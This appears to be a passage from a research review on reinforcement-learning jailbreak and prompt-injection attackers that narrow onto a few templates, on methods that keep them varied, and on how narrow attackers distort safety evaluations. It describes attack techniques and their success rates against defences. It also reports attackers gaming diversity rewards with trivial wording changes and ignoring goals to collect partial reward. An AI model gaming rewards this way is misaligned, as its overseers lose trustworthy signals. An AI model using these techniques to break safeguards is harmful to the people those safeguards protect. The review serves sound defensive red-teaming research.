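In the standard run, the most common opening made up only 7 to 16 percent of attacks between rounds 7 and 11, before one opening came to dominate. An opening that started out common and grew steadily would not produce this pattern. Tava identified the most common opening separately in each round, so the one that eventually dominated may have been rare at first.

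### The success edge and its reinforcement

The two remaining candidates fit together. A success edge would determine which attacks the reward favours, and reinforcement would make those attacks more common.

The evidence that attacks resembling an earlier success do better is fairly consistent. In all three runs, the attacks most similar to an earlier success had a success rate 13 to 14 percentage points higher than other attacks over rounds 2 to 12. Over the later rounds, the gap was 10 to 14 points. The comparison is between attacks on the same request, so differences in difficulty between requests can't explain the gap.

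Attacks with the most common opening also succeeded 5 to 16 percentage points more often than the rest. This comparison pools different requests, so part of the gap could come from the attacker using that opening more often on easy requests.

If reinforcement narrows the attacker, successful attacks should be less varied than attacks in general. Tava compared the two at all 72 attacker updates of the first study, and the successful attacks were less varied every time. In the three newer runs, the spread among successful attacks was 70 to 93 percent of the spread among all valid attacks on the same requests. The smaller number of successes doesn't explain this difference, because the average distance between attacks in a random subset should match that of the full set.

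These differences are large enough to explain the whole decline. If every update made the attacker reproduce only its successes and kept 93 percent of the spread, about 18 percent of the initial spread would remain after 24 updates, compared with 55 percent in the standard run.

But the 72 comparisons don't show that the updates had this effect. Successful attacks were already less varied than the rest in the first round, which the attacker wrote before any training. The pattern shows that the reward favors less varied attacks, but not how far training moved the attacker toward them.

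The advantages also favored the leading opening. In the standard run, attacks with that opening had an average advantage between +0.07 and +0.28 in rounds 9 to 14, while the other attacks averaged slightly below zero. From round 17 on, attacks with the opening averaged about zero, and for several rounds the others averaged between −0.12 and −0.18. This shift occurs because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so a better kind of attack has a large positive average while it is rare and an average near zero once it dominates. It doesn't mean that training switched from rewarding the opening to penalizing its alternatives.

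Tava concludes that the narrowing appears to originate between the judge's verdict and the next round of attacks. Some attacks succeed more often, the pass/fail reward does not favour variety, and the updates then seem to make the successful attacks more common. This is the best of the six explanations, but the last step has not been tested directly. A direct test would require measuring the probability of a fixed set of attacks under the attacker before and after each update.

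An indirect test weakly supported this account of reinforcement. If the account is right, a strategy that is overrepresented among successes should gain share in the next round. The correlation between overrepresentation and gain in share was 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three older runs, and 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30 in the three newer ones. The seven strategy labels may be too coarse to detect the effect, since in one of the older runs attacks within the same strategy became more alike even as the mix of strategies became more even.

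The higher success rate could be partly a result of training, because an attacker that often writes the same template may get better at it. It could also reflect bias in the single classifier that judged every attack. Most importantly, all six runs used the same reward, so the results can't show what would have happened under a different one.

### AdvGRPO

Tava's first study set out to reproduce a result from AdvGRPO, a method that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2026. AdvGRPO trains an attacker first and can then train it alternately with a target. Its rewards are graded. For each reply, GPT-4.1 gives scores from 0 to 10 for how well the reply matches the request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$). The main reward is

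$$\mathcal A=\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

An irrelevant reply therefore earns nothing, however harmful it is. A second reward, with half the weight, scores the attack on how faithful it is to the request, how coherent it is and how well it follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions.

Training with this method raised a 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate on test requests from AdvBench from 23 to 79 percent in single-message attacks on GPT-4.1. In conversations of up to five turns, the trained attacker succeeded on 90 percent.

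But the attacks were narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the attacker's token entropy high: an entropy bonus on the first five tokens, and OPEFO, the balancing method whose attacks were mostly set in thrillers and crime novels. They trained three single-message attackers for 200 steps each and sampled eight attacks per test request.

| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
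|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus increased variety a little but lowered success by about ten points. It was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the text incoherent. OPEFO had little effect on either variety or success.

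The table doesn't include the untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety training removed. The evidence that the attacks narrowed over time is a fall in token entropy, which is a poor measure of template variety, and the team's reading of the attacks.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the reward, because GRPO favours whichever framing reliably works and doesn't encourage alternatives. Tava's explanation is much the same. But the three attackers differed in entropy control rather than reward, so this experiment doesn't test the explanation either.

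This comparison does weaken two other explanations for the narrow attacks. Target training can't have caused them, because the target was a fixed GPT-4.1. Silent groups and lone successes are also less likely to be the main cause, because graded rewards distinguish between failures far more often than a pass/fail verdict does.

In AdvGRPO, the narrowing may come from the second reward, which the attacker earns by following the strategy in its instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try training with several different instructions, which they suggest might increase variety. Tava's attackers narrowed without receiving any strategy descriptions, so such instructions can't be necessary for narrowing.

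### An attacker that stayed almost as varied

The general-purpose attacker that Padmakumar and colleagues trained at NVIDIA seems to be an exception. Its success rate rose sharply under a nearly pass/fail reward, but the best trained models' successful attacks were on average only slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Several differences in method could explain this.

| | Tava | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Padmakumar and colleagues |
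|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Pass/fail | Graded | Pass/fail, plus a penalty for malformed output |
| Strategy in the prompt | None | One strategy instruction | A disguise method that varies between prompts |
| Training material | 96 requests, reused every round | Requests sampled from AdvBench | 36,220 prompts for 15 goals |
| Attempts per prompt | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Success rate before training | About 4% | 23% | 34% |
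| KL weight | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Attacks compared for variety | All valid attacks on the same request | All sampled attacks on the same request | Successful attacks on the same goal, from different prompts |

The prompts are the most obvious difference. For each goal, another language model supplied specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise it, and each prompt specified which example and disguise the attacker should use. The trained attacker often followed these instructions, so much of the variety came from the prompts. An attacker that is given a disguise with each prompt has less freedom to drop the less successful approaches than one that chooses its own, unless it learns to ignore the instruction.

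The prompts also affect the measurement. Padmakumar and colleagues compared embeddings of attacks that shared a broad goal, such as getting the target to produce insults, but came from prompts with different examples. Embeddings depend heavily on what a text asks for, so different examples keep the embeddings apart even when the attacks share a template. Comparing several attacks written for the same prompt would be a closer equivalent to ADR.

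Measuring only successful attacks also hides some narrowing, because an untrained attacker's successes are already less varied than its other attacks. In Tava's three older runs, the ratio of the spread among successes to the spread among all attacks rose by 5 to 13 percent between the first and last three updates. An ADR of 0.62 for all attacks would therefore correspond to roughly 0.65 to 0.70 for successes alone, which explains at most a small part of the contrast.

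Padmakumar and colleagues also found that the more successful trained models produced more varied successes, which seems to contradict Tava's finding that variety fell as success rose. The measure may explain this too. When an attacker succeeds on more prompts, its successes cover more examples and so look more varied, even if its templates don't change. By the same reasoning, training should have made the successes look more varied, but they became slightly less varied, so the attacker's templates may have narrowed more than the figures indicate.

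The number of goals might affect how much attackers narrow, since a template that works for one goal may fail for another. The team's single-goal attackers wrote simpler attacks, but the team doesn't report how varied those attacks were.

Shorter training can't explain the difference. Three passes through the NVIDIA prompts, with five attempts at each, come to about 540,000 attacks, almost fifteen times the 36,864 in each of Tava's older runs. Repetition might matter more than the length of training, because Tava's attackers saw the same 96 requests in all 24 rounds. The NVIDIA team also used a learning rate of one millionth, 1/200 of Tava's standard rate, although the effect of a learning rate depends on how much of the model is trained.

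A stronger KL penalty can't explain it either, since the NVIDIA attacker had the weakest penalty of the three. The higher starting success rate is a more plausible explanation, because an attacker that starts at 34 percent already has many working attacks to reinforce, while one that starts at 4 percent may build on the few it finds first.

All the NVIDIA results come from single runs. They give a reason to test varied prompts, but they don't show that a pass/fail reward is harmless.

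### An experiment to separate the causes

The missing experiment would change the reward and keep everything else the same. Researchers could train attackers from one starting model against one frozen target, with at least five random seeds for each of three rewards:

- **The ordinary pass/fail verdict.**
- **Shuffled verdicts.** The code would randomly reassign the verdicts within each group. The number of successes and the size of the advantages would stay the same, but the reward would no longer depend on what an attack contains.
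- **Verdicts relative to the template.** The code would subtract the average success rate of an attack's template from its verdict. A template would then get no extra credit for working better than others, but the attacker could still learn to write better attacks within each template.

If attackers trained on shuffled verdicts narrowed as much as ordinary attackers after the same number of updates, noisy updates would be enough to explain the narrowing. If they kept their variety, the narrowing would depend on which attacks succeed. Training with the third reward would then show how much of the narrowing comes from differences between templates. Attackers trained this way might learn more slowly, so they should be compared with ordinary attackers at equal success rates.

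The same experiment could test the prompts by assigning a disguise method in half of the runs. Researchers would need to measure variety both within and across prompts so they don't mistake variety in the instructions for variety in the attacker.

Tava also suggests changing the reward and running some checks that take fewer resources. A second judge and human reviewers could rescore the recorded replies to show whether the advantage in success rate reflects the first judge's preferences. Sending the same attacks to another target could show whether the advantage reflects a weakness of Phi-4-mini.

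## Training methods that reward or preserve variety

Researchers have tried to keep attackers varied with novelty bonuses, training that matches a distribution, a target that learns during the run, and rewards for neglected strategies. Each method is based on an assumption about why attackers settle on a few attacks, so its results are evidence about that assumption. The evidence is only indirect, because a bonus for variety discourages repetition whatever its cause. A method that fails, or that increases only the kind of variety it measures, can be more informative than one that works.

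### Novelty bonuses

If attackers collapse onto a few templates because the reward doesn't depend on variety, rewarding variety should help. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues tested a version that penalizes attacks for sharing wording with those from the last ten batches and for having similar embeddings. It also includes a small entropy bonus.

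Against GPT-4 Turbo, the bonus raised the mean distance between attacks from 0.02 to 0.08 but cut the success rate from 96 to 69 percent. The standard deviation between the three runs was 42 points, so at least one run must have done far worse than the others. The attacks still looked fairly uniform to human readers. Kwon and colleagues got a similar result against a small Qwen target, where the bonus cut success from 92 to 37 percent and the successes fell into four groups instead of three. But both teams were testing a competing method and may not have tuned it as well as its inventors would have.

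One possible reason for the weak results is that this bonus rewards change over time. An attacker can earn it by moving from one template to the next, so it may produce many templates over a whole run while using only one at a time. It can also return to an abandoned template, which counts as new again after ten batches.

OpenAI's multi-step method compares attacks on the same goal instead. A language model first writes a varied list of goals, each with an example attack and a yes-or-no test of success. The attacker gets a higher reward for staying close to the example, which should make attacks on different goals differ. With only these parts, the attacks scored well on the usual diversity measures, but Beutel and colleagues read them and found that the attacker had often learned a relatively small set of tactics. For example, it used the same satirical frame for unrelated goals.

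They therefore had the attacker write five attacks in a row on each goal, with its earlier attempts and their results in view. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos(s_t,s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the embedding of attempt $t$ after the code removes the directions that encode the goals. This leaves mostly the style of the attack, so the attacker earns more when its style is far from that of its most similar earlier attempt. The code multiplies this term by the reward for success, which means that a novel failure earns little. It also multiplies by a length penalty, because the attacker could otherwise increase its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text.

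The table gives averages over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Larger distances mean more variety.

| Jailbreak attacker | Success rate | Distance | Style distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals and examples | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step, ordinary distance | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
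| Multi-step, style distance | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding style distance increased it but left ordinary distance about the same. Variety seems to increase mainly in the way the reward measures, which fits the claim that a success-only reward does not preserve variety.

But the success rates in the table count any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. The single-step attacker succeeded only 15 percent of the time by the tests written for the individual goals, and the multi-step attackers 3 percent. The success reward averaged the two scores, so the attacker could get half of it while ignoring its goal, and it mostly did. The multi-step attackers succeeded 35 to 42 percent of the time on prompt injections, where the goal's own test was the only measure of success.

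Attackers can also earn a diversity bonus without changing strategy. RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker, includes optional rewards for differences in wording or embeddings. According to He, Wang and colleagues, its developers reported that the attacker earned these rewards by changing letter case and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. PISmith, a similar system, uses an entropy bonus that shrinks once the group's average reward passes a threshold, so the pressure to explore weakens when the attacker has found something that works.

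### Matching a distribution

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi_\theta(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}R(y')$$

Two attacks with equal rewards should then be equally common, and an attack with a reward of 0.6 should be only 1.2 times as common as one with 0.5. Only one distribution satisfies the equation, so there is no longer a set of policies tied for best.

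The usual training loss, called trajectory balance, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TB}}(y)=\big(\log Z_\theta+\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log R(y)\big)^2$$

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so training has to estimate $Z$ along with the attacker's weights. Kwon and colleagues blame this estimate for much of the instability and collapse in GFlowNet attackers. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, compares pairs of attacks instead:

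$$\mathcal L_{\text{CTB}}(y_1,y_2)=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right)^2$$

$Z$ cancels out, and the loss is zero for the same attacker as before. The average update, up to a constant factor, is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\log R(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y)-c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where $c$ is the average of $\log R-\log\pi_\theta$. This is an ordinary policy gradient with an unusual reward, since each attack loses credit for being common. If the attacker writes one attack ten times as often as another with the same $R$, the common one scores lower by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The penalty counteracts the tendency of the most common template to grow fastest.

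Stable-GFlowNet also has two filters. One ignores pairs whose rewards are so close that the difference may be noise. The other sets the reward to zero if an attack's seven least likely tokens are too improbable under a reference model, which excludes gibberish.

The fluency filter matters because, with enough gibberish available, even a perfect GFlowNet would write mostly gibberish. If a million gibberish texts each had a reward of 0.2 and a thousand working attacks each had a reward of 0.9, it would write working attacks only 0.45 percent of the time. Kwon and colleagues describe convergence on gibberish as a local optimum, but the exact solution can have the same problem.

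They trained attackers against a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and sampled 1,024 attacks from each. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Attacker | Success rate | Groups of similar successes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The ordinary GFlowNet's objective calls for variety, but training didn't reach that objective, and the model collapsed. Its attacks used a vocabulary of about 78 words, and their Self-BLEU was 0.98, close to complete repetition.

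When the components were tested separately, the largest gain came from changing the reward, not from stabilizing the training. With the original reward, which multiplies the judge's score by the reference model's probability, a GFlowNet found 14 groups. Replacing the probability with the fluency filter raised the number to 67. Adding the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121.

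Still, the increase from 67 to 108 groups is useful evidence about instability. The two losses have the same ideal attacker and used the same reward, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. The increase is about three times the standard deviation between runs of the full method. Comparing pairs isn't essential, though, because subtracting the batch average led to 106 groups and a higher success rate than the pairwise loss, 91 against 83 percent.

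The original GFlowNet reward also helps separate the objective from the training. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use a version of it:

$$R(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the judge's average score. A distribution proportional to this reward is the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. A GFlowNet and a policy-gradient attacker can therefore have the same optimal policy, which puts much more probability on slightly better templates when $\beta$ is small. If one stays more varied than the other at the same $\beta$, the difference must come from how training proceeds or from what the model can represent.

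All of these experiments used graded scores. Pass/fail verdicts would weaken the promise of proportional sampling, because the loss uses the logarithm of the reward and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Suppose a failure gets a tiny reward $\varepsilon$ instead, and the attacker sees one verdict per attack. The loss then matches the average logarithm, so two attacks with success rates $p_i$ and $p_j$ end up with odds of

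$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=e^{(p_i-p_j)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one millionth, an attack that works 60 percent of the time becomes four times as common as one that works 50 percent of the time, rather than 1.2 times. Averaging several verdicts before taking the logarithm would bring the ratio closer to 1.2 but would require more queries.

Stable-GFlowNet is also unstable in some ways. It found no successful attacks when the fluency cutoff was −20 or lower, while values around −10 worked well. When the threshold for ignoring close pairs was far too high, the success rate hardly changed but the number of groups dropped. Results on other targets also varied widely. Against a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate averaged 15 percent, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. Kwon and colleagues tested only single messages, so it's unclear how the method would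 perform in conversations.

### Changing the target during training

Yun and colleagues argue that both novelty bonuses and GFlowNets do too little to push attacker models beyond easy weaknesses. In their experiments, a GFlowNet's attacks could be far apart in embedding space yet mostly concern one category of harm, such as privacy violations.

Their method removes the reward for weaknesses the attacker has already found. After each round, the code fine-tunes the target to refuse the successful attacks collected so far. It then resets the attacker to its starting weights and clears its memory of past attacks, so that earlier attack patterns don't carry over. The default is five rounds. The team then trains a final attacker to imitate the successful attacks from every round.

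If attackers repeat a few attacks because easy weaknesses keep earning reward, this procedure should lead them to new weaknesses. To test this, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the target to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then tested each copy against the other method's attacks. About 31 percent of the Active Attacks prompts worked against the copy trained to refuse the GFlowNet's attacks, but only 0.07 percent of the GFlowNet's prompts worked against the copy trained to refuse Active Attacks.

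This is good evidence that the new attacks covered weaknesses the GFlowNet had missed, and it doesn't depend on an embedding or a list of strategies. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of more than 400 times, is much less reliable because it divides by a rate of 0.07 percent, which is only about two attacks in 3,000. One or two more successes would change the ratio greatly.

The extra target training added 78 minutes, or 6 percent, to a run of about 22.5 hours. Adding the procedure to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty bonus also produced attackers that did better in swapped tests, so the benefit isn't specific to GFlowNets.

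The Active Attacks result is consistent with Tava's, where the attackers narrowed even though their target was learning. Tava's target updates were weak, and the same attacker continued from round to round. Tava also measured one attacker at a time, whereas Active Attacks pools the discoveries of five, so the pooled set could be broad even if each attacker narrowed. The result therefore favours the view that attackers stay with certain attacks because those succeed more often, but it doesn't show that any single attacker stayed varied. The main comparison in Active Attacks also changes the target and resets the attacker together, so either could be responsible for much of the gain.

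The method requires retraining the target, which an outside tester would not normally have permission to do. Attacks from later rounds succeed against a modified target, so a tester should try them on the original before counting them as its weaknesses. Yun and colleagues checked that the final target kept its scores on six general benchmarks, but those benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not how often the target refuses harmless requests.

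### Rewarding neglected strategies

Song and colleagues reward differences in strategy directly in CoFiBreak, using a language model's labels for each turn. If $p_{i,k}$ is the share of strategy $k$ in conversation $i$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average share among the effective attacks on the same request, the strategy reward is

$$R_i^{\text{strat}}=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

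The first term is large when a conversation uses strategies that the rest of the group rarely uses. The second term, with $\alpha=0.3$, slightly favours conversations that concentrate on fewer strategies.

If three of four effective attacks use strategy A and one uses strategy B, standardization gives the B attack +1.73 and each A attack −0.58, the same values as for one success and three failures under a pass/fail reward. CoFiBreak gives this term a weight of 0.7, which pushes the attacker strongly towards B. If all four attacks use A, each gets zero, so the reward can make a rare strategy more common only after the attacker has found it by chance.

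Two further terms discourage repeated wording within a strategy. The first rewards distance from the most similar attack in the group, and the second rewards distance from the most similar attacks in earlier training. Both measure distance using embeddings, after the code has erased the request from them.

Only attacks above an effectiveness threshold can earn any of these bonuses. When Song and colleagues lowered the threshold to zero, variety increased but single-attempt success fell from 67 to 41 percent. The other component tests are less conclusive. Removing the strategy term lowered success from 67 to 57 percent, but each rate is based on 150 attempts at 30 requests, so the difference could be partly chance. Raising the bonus to about twice its chosen weight reduced the share of requests broken within five attempts from 93 to 73 percent.

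The full attacker, trained against Llama-3.1-8B, reached an ASR@10 of 98.8 percent on AdvBench, but 80 percent of AdvBench was also its training data. HarmBench is a cleaner test. SEMA is the most useful baseline there because CoFiBreak uses SEMA's reward for success and adds the diversity terms.

| HarmBench result | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| ASR@1, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.6% | 68.6% |
| ASR@10, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 98.1% |
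| ASR@10, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.5% | 52.8% |
| ASR@10, GPT-5-mini | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| Embedding distance, request erased | 0.20 | 0.36 |

On the training target, the two attackers are almost equally successful but differ greatly in variety, as the flat-objective argument predicts. Their success rates differ more on targets they had not trained against. Variety doesn't guarantee an advantage there, though, since SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini on AdvBench, with an ASR@10 of 26.9 percent compared with 20.0 percent for the other attacker.

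CoFiBreak also found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many fine-grained strategies as SEMA in the same number of successful attacks on three frontier models. The paper calls SEMA the strongest baseline in terms of attack success, but SEMA had the lowest embedding distance of the multi-turn attackers, so a comparison with a more varied one might give a smaller ratio. CoFiBreak still found more strategies than every baseline over the range that could be compared.

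TROJail has no diversity reward, yet its embedding distance on HarmBench was 0.37, slightly above CoFiBreak's, so a success-based reward doesn't always produce a low distance. A high distance doesn't guarantee useful attacks either, since TROJail's ASR@10 was much lower than CoFiBreak's, at 81 percent on Llama and 15 percent on Claude Opus 4.6.

### A list of strategies that grows

CoFiBreak can reward only the strategies on its fixed list. PIPETTE, the prompt-injection system from He, Wang and colleagues, rewards attacks that its learned dictionary cannot explain:

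$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times\big(1-\text{ES}\big)$$

Success is 0 or 1, and ES is the explainability score. The code regularly rebuilds the dictionary, adding new strategies and keeping the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to an abandoned strategy, as it could with a ten-batch memory.

He, Wang and colleagues motivate this reward by showing that a larger set of successful attacks isn't necessarily better training data. Against a small Qwen agent, PISmith broke 69 percent of their training tasks and supplied 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33 percent and supplied 4,282. But the agent trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks then failed on 47.5 percent of test tasks under the worst of three new attacks, compared with 27.5 percent for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

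The PISmith data did worse in three of four such comparisons, but there were only 40 test tasks, and all but one of the differences were one or two tasks. The results show that more successes do not always help, but they are weak evidence that a lack of strategies caused the worse results.

PIPETTE's dictionaries explained unseen injections much better than those built from RL-Hammer's attacks, with scores of about 0.60 for the Qwen agent and 0.77 for a Llama agent. Agents trained with the complete system failed on 0 to 10 percent of tasks in one benchmark under attacks that adapted to them. The system also uses a new method of training agents to resist attacks, so the variety of the attacks doesn't account for the whole result.

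PIPETTE's formula has a weakness when successes are rare, because it standardizes the coverage reward within each group. If only one attack in a group of sixteen succeeds, its coverage advantage is +3.87 whether its raw bonus is 1 or 0.25, because every other attack has zero. A mostly familiar attack therefore gets the same advantage as an entirely new one. Only a fully explained attack, with a raw bonus of exactly zero, gets none. The bonus starts to distinguish properly between degrees of novelty when a group has at least two successes.

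CoFiBreak, by contrast, standardizes its bonuses over only the effective attacks, so a lone effective attack has nothing to be compared with and gets no strategy advantage. In both systems, the bonus helps mainly after the attacker has begun to succeed regularly, and it provides no signal in a group where every attack fails.

### Comparing success, variety and cost

The table sets each method against its closest baseline. The figures in different rows are not on a common scale.

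| Method | Success | Variety | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step with style reward, Beutel and colleagues | 79%, against 96% for success reward only | Style distance 0.48, against 0.05 | Five attacks per goal in training |
| Stable-GFlowNet, Kwon and colleagues | 92.6%, against 93.8% for GFlowNet | 134 groups, against 18 | Almost none over GFlowNet |
| Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues | 31% in the swapped test, against 0.07% | More categories of harm | 6% more training time |
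| CoFiBreak, Song and colleagues | 98.1% ASR@10, same as SEMA | 1.6–2.0 times as many strategies | About $24 per run for judging |
| PIPETTE, He, Wang and colleagues | 0–10% failures after training the agent | Explainability 0.60 and 0.77, against 0.20 and 0.35 | Model calls to describe and grade successes |

The GFlowNet attackers choose their own topics, so their groups can differ in subject as well as in template. CoFiBreak gives its attackers a request and excludes that request from its distances as far as possible. The 134 groups therefore can't be compared with a count of strategies, even roughly. The number of groups also depends on the number of successes. In Kwon and colleagues' test, an attacker called Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 groups, but these came from about 75 successes, so almost every success was different. Stable-GFlowNet had about seven successes per group.

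Attack methods use compute at different stages. CoFiBreak runs its judges during training and then writes an attack in about 0.05 seconds. Crescendo, which prompts a model to escalate a conversation step by step, needs no attacker training but takes 2.6 seconds and eleven model calls per attack. A tester who needs a few hundred attacks may prefer Crescendo, while one who needs a million would probably train an attacker.

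The closest thing to a direct comparison is between Stable-GFlowNet and Active Attacks. Both teams used the same small Qwen models as attacker and target, and both tested their attacks on a target trained to refuse attacks from a GFlowNet. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5 percent of the time and Active Attacks 31 percent. But the teams used different versions of the Llama Guard classifier as judge and each trained its own GFlowNet, so the gap doesn't show which method is better. The two methods could be combined, since Stable-GFlowNet changes the attacker's loss and Active Attacks changes the target.

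## What a narrow attacker does to a safety evaluation

An evaluation that uses a trained attacker usually reports the attacker's success rate, which estimates how often that attacker succeeds against one target, on a particular set of requests and according to a particular judge. The rate doesn't measure how many weaknesses the target has, so an attacker with one template that works 90 percent of the time gets the same score as an attacker with twenty such templates.

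A high attack success rate proves that a weakness exists, as long as the judge is right and the target should have refused the requests. The second condition may not hold. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten requests that an earlier jailbreak study had filed under political activities. Answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's usage policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two.

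### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attacker succeeds on 30 percent of its attempts and gets ten attempts at each request. If every attempt at every request has an independent 30 percent chance, the attacker succeeds at least once on nearly all requests:

$$1-(1-0.3)^{10}\approx 0.97$$

Now suppose the attacker has a single template that always works on 30 percent of the requests and never works on the rest. It still succeeds on 30 percent of attempts, but nine more attempts at the same request add nothing, so ASR@10 is also 30 percent. Real attackers usually fall between these two cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same request, a standard model of correlated successes (the beta-binomial) gives an ASR@10 of about 62 percent.

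Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect without an attacker. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models 49 times each, under various settings. The success rate per try stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, which make replies most random. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

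Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a prompt-injection attacker that succeeded on 18.3 percent of single attempts against one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. With ten attempts per test case, it broke 45 percent of the cases, whereas ten independent attempts with the same 18.3 percent chance on every case would have broken 87 percent.

This gap doesn't prove that the attacker was narrow, since some test cases may be harder than others. Its ASR@10 ranged from 32 percent on shopping tasks to 58 percent on software tasks. Trying a different attacker on the test cases where all ten attempts failed could separate the two explanations.

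Correlation also makes results look more precise than they are. A standard correction, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, $m$ is the number in each cluster of related attempts, and $\rho$ is the correlation within a cluster. If a thousand attacks share one template and have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide roughly as much information as ten independent attacks.

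Kaur counts a whole campaign as a single trial when each attempt builds on earlier ones, and an independent repeat means starting again with a different seed or operator. By that standard, one training run is one trial of whether training can break the target, however many attacks the run produces.

### Comparing targets

Success rates are a poor way to rank targets if the attacker has specialized in one of them. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the target it had trained on and was more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. Attackers also often collapsed in early self-play experiments with a single target, so the team added many more targets.

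In one test, researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models, then replayed the attacks it found for each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer. So if an attacker breaks the model it was trained against 80 percent of the time and another model only 20 percent of the time, the second model may still be no safer.

The judge can also create a false difference between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both truly fail 50 percent of the time, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each. The measured attack success rates are 46 and 60 percent, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two targets.

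### Blocking one template

An attacker uses template A in 90 percent of its attacks, with an 80 percent success rate, and template B in the other 10 percent, with a 60 percent success rate. Overall, it succeeds 78 percent of the time. The developer then teaches the target to refuse template A.

If the attacker doesn't change, its success rate falls to 6 percent, even though template B still works 60 percent of the time. Retraining could shift the attacker to template B and bring the measured rate back up to 60 percent. A lower rate after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the model is safer unless the developer also retrained the attacker.

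Training the attacker and target together can create a similar problem. Over the first six rounds of the standard run in Tava's second study, hypothetical framing grew from 16 to 56 percent of the successful attacks used to train the target. This gave the target less opportunity to learn about other kinds of attack.

### Hardened targets and fresh attackers

In the swapped tests by Yun and colleagues, a target trained to refuse one attacker's prompts often failed against another's. This is some of the most direct evidence that training on a narrow attacker can give narrow protection.

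In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found similar weaknesses in defences trained on fixed collections of attacks. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. MetaSecAlign failed on 2 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, but a search method that adapted to the defence succeeded 96 percent of the time. A reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against another defence, Circuit Breakers, on every HarmBench request.

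These attacks were both new and stronger, so the results don't show how much of the failure came from narrow training data. The defences were also trained on a mixture of handwritten and optimized attacks rather than on the output of a collapsed attacker.

A defence designed with adaptive attacks in mind can still fail against an unfamiliar attacker. Yin and colleagues tested a model hardened with one such defence, SecOPD. A standard fixed attack succeeded 3.6 percent of the time. An attacker whose training had not included this model succeeded on 49 percent of single attempts and broke 87 percent of test cases within ten attempts.

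Some evidence points the other way. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained targets alongside their attackers, then tested the targets on four public sets of attacks. The targets failed much less often than the original model, so the protection extended beyond the attacks used in training. Training with a larger attacker also produced a more robust target. But fixed benchmarks can't adapt to the target, so these results don't show how well the targets would resist a new attacker.

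OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on more than the attacks used in training. The team trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of training and tested the model on them. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89 percent in one. With one grading error corrected, the results also showed that it resisted every human-written attack from a 2025 contest. When GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, fewer than 4 percent succeeded.

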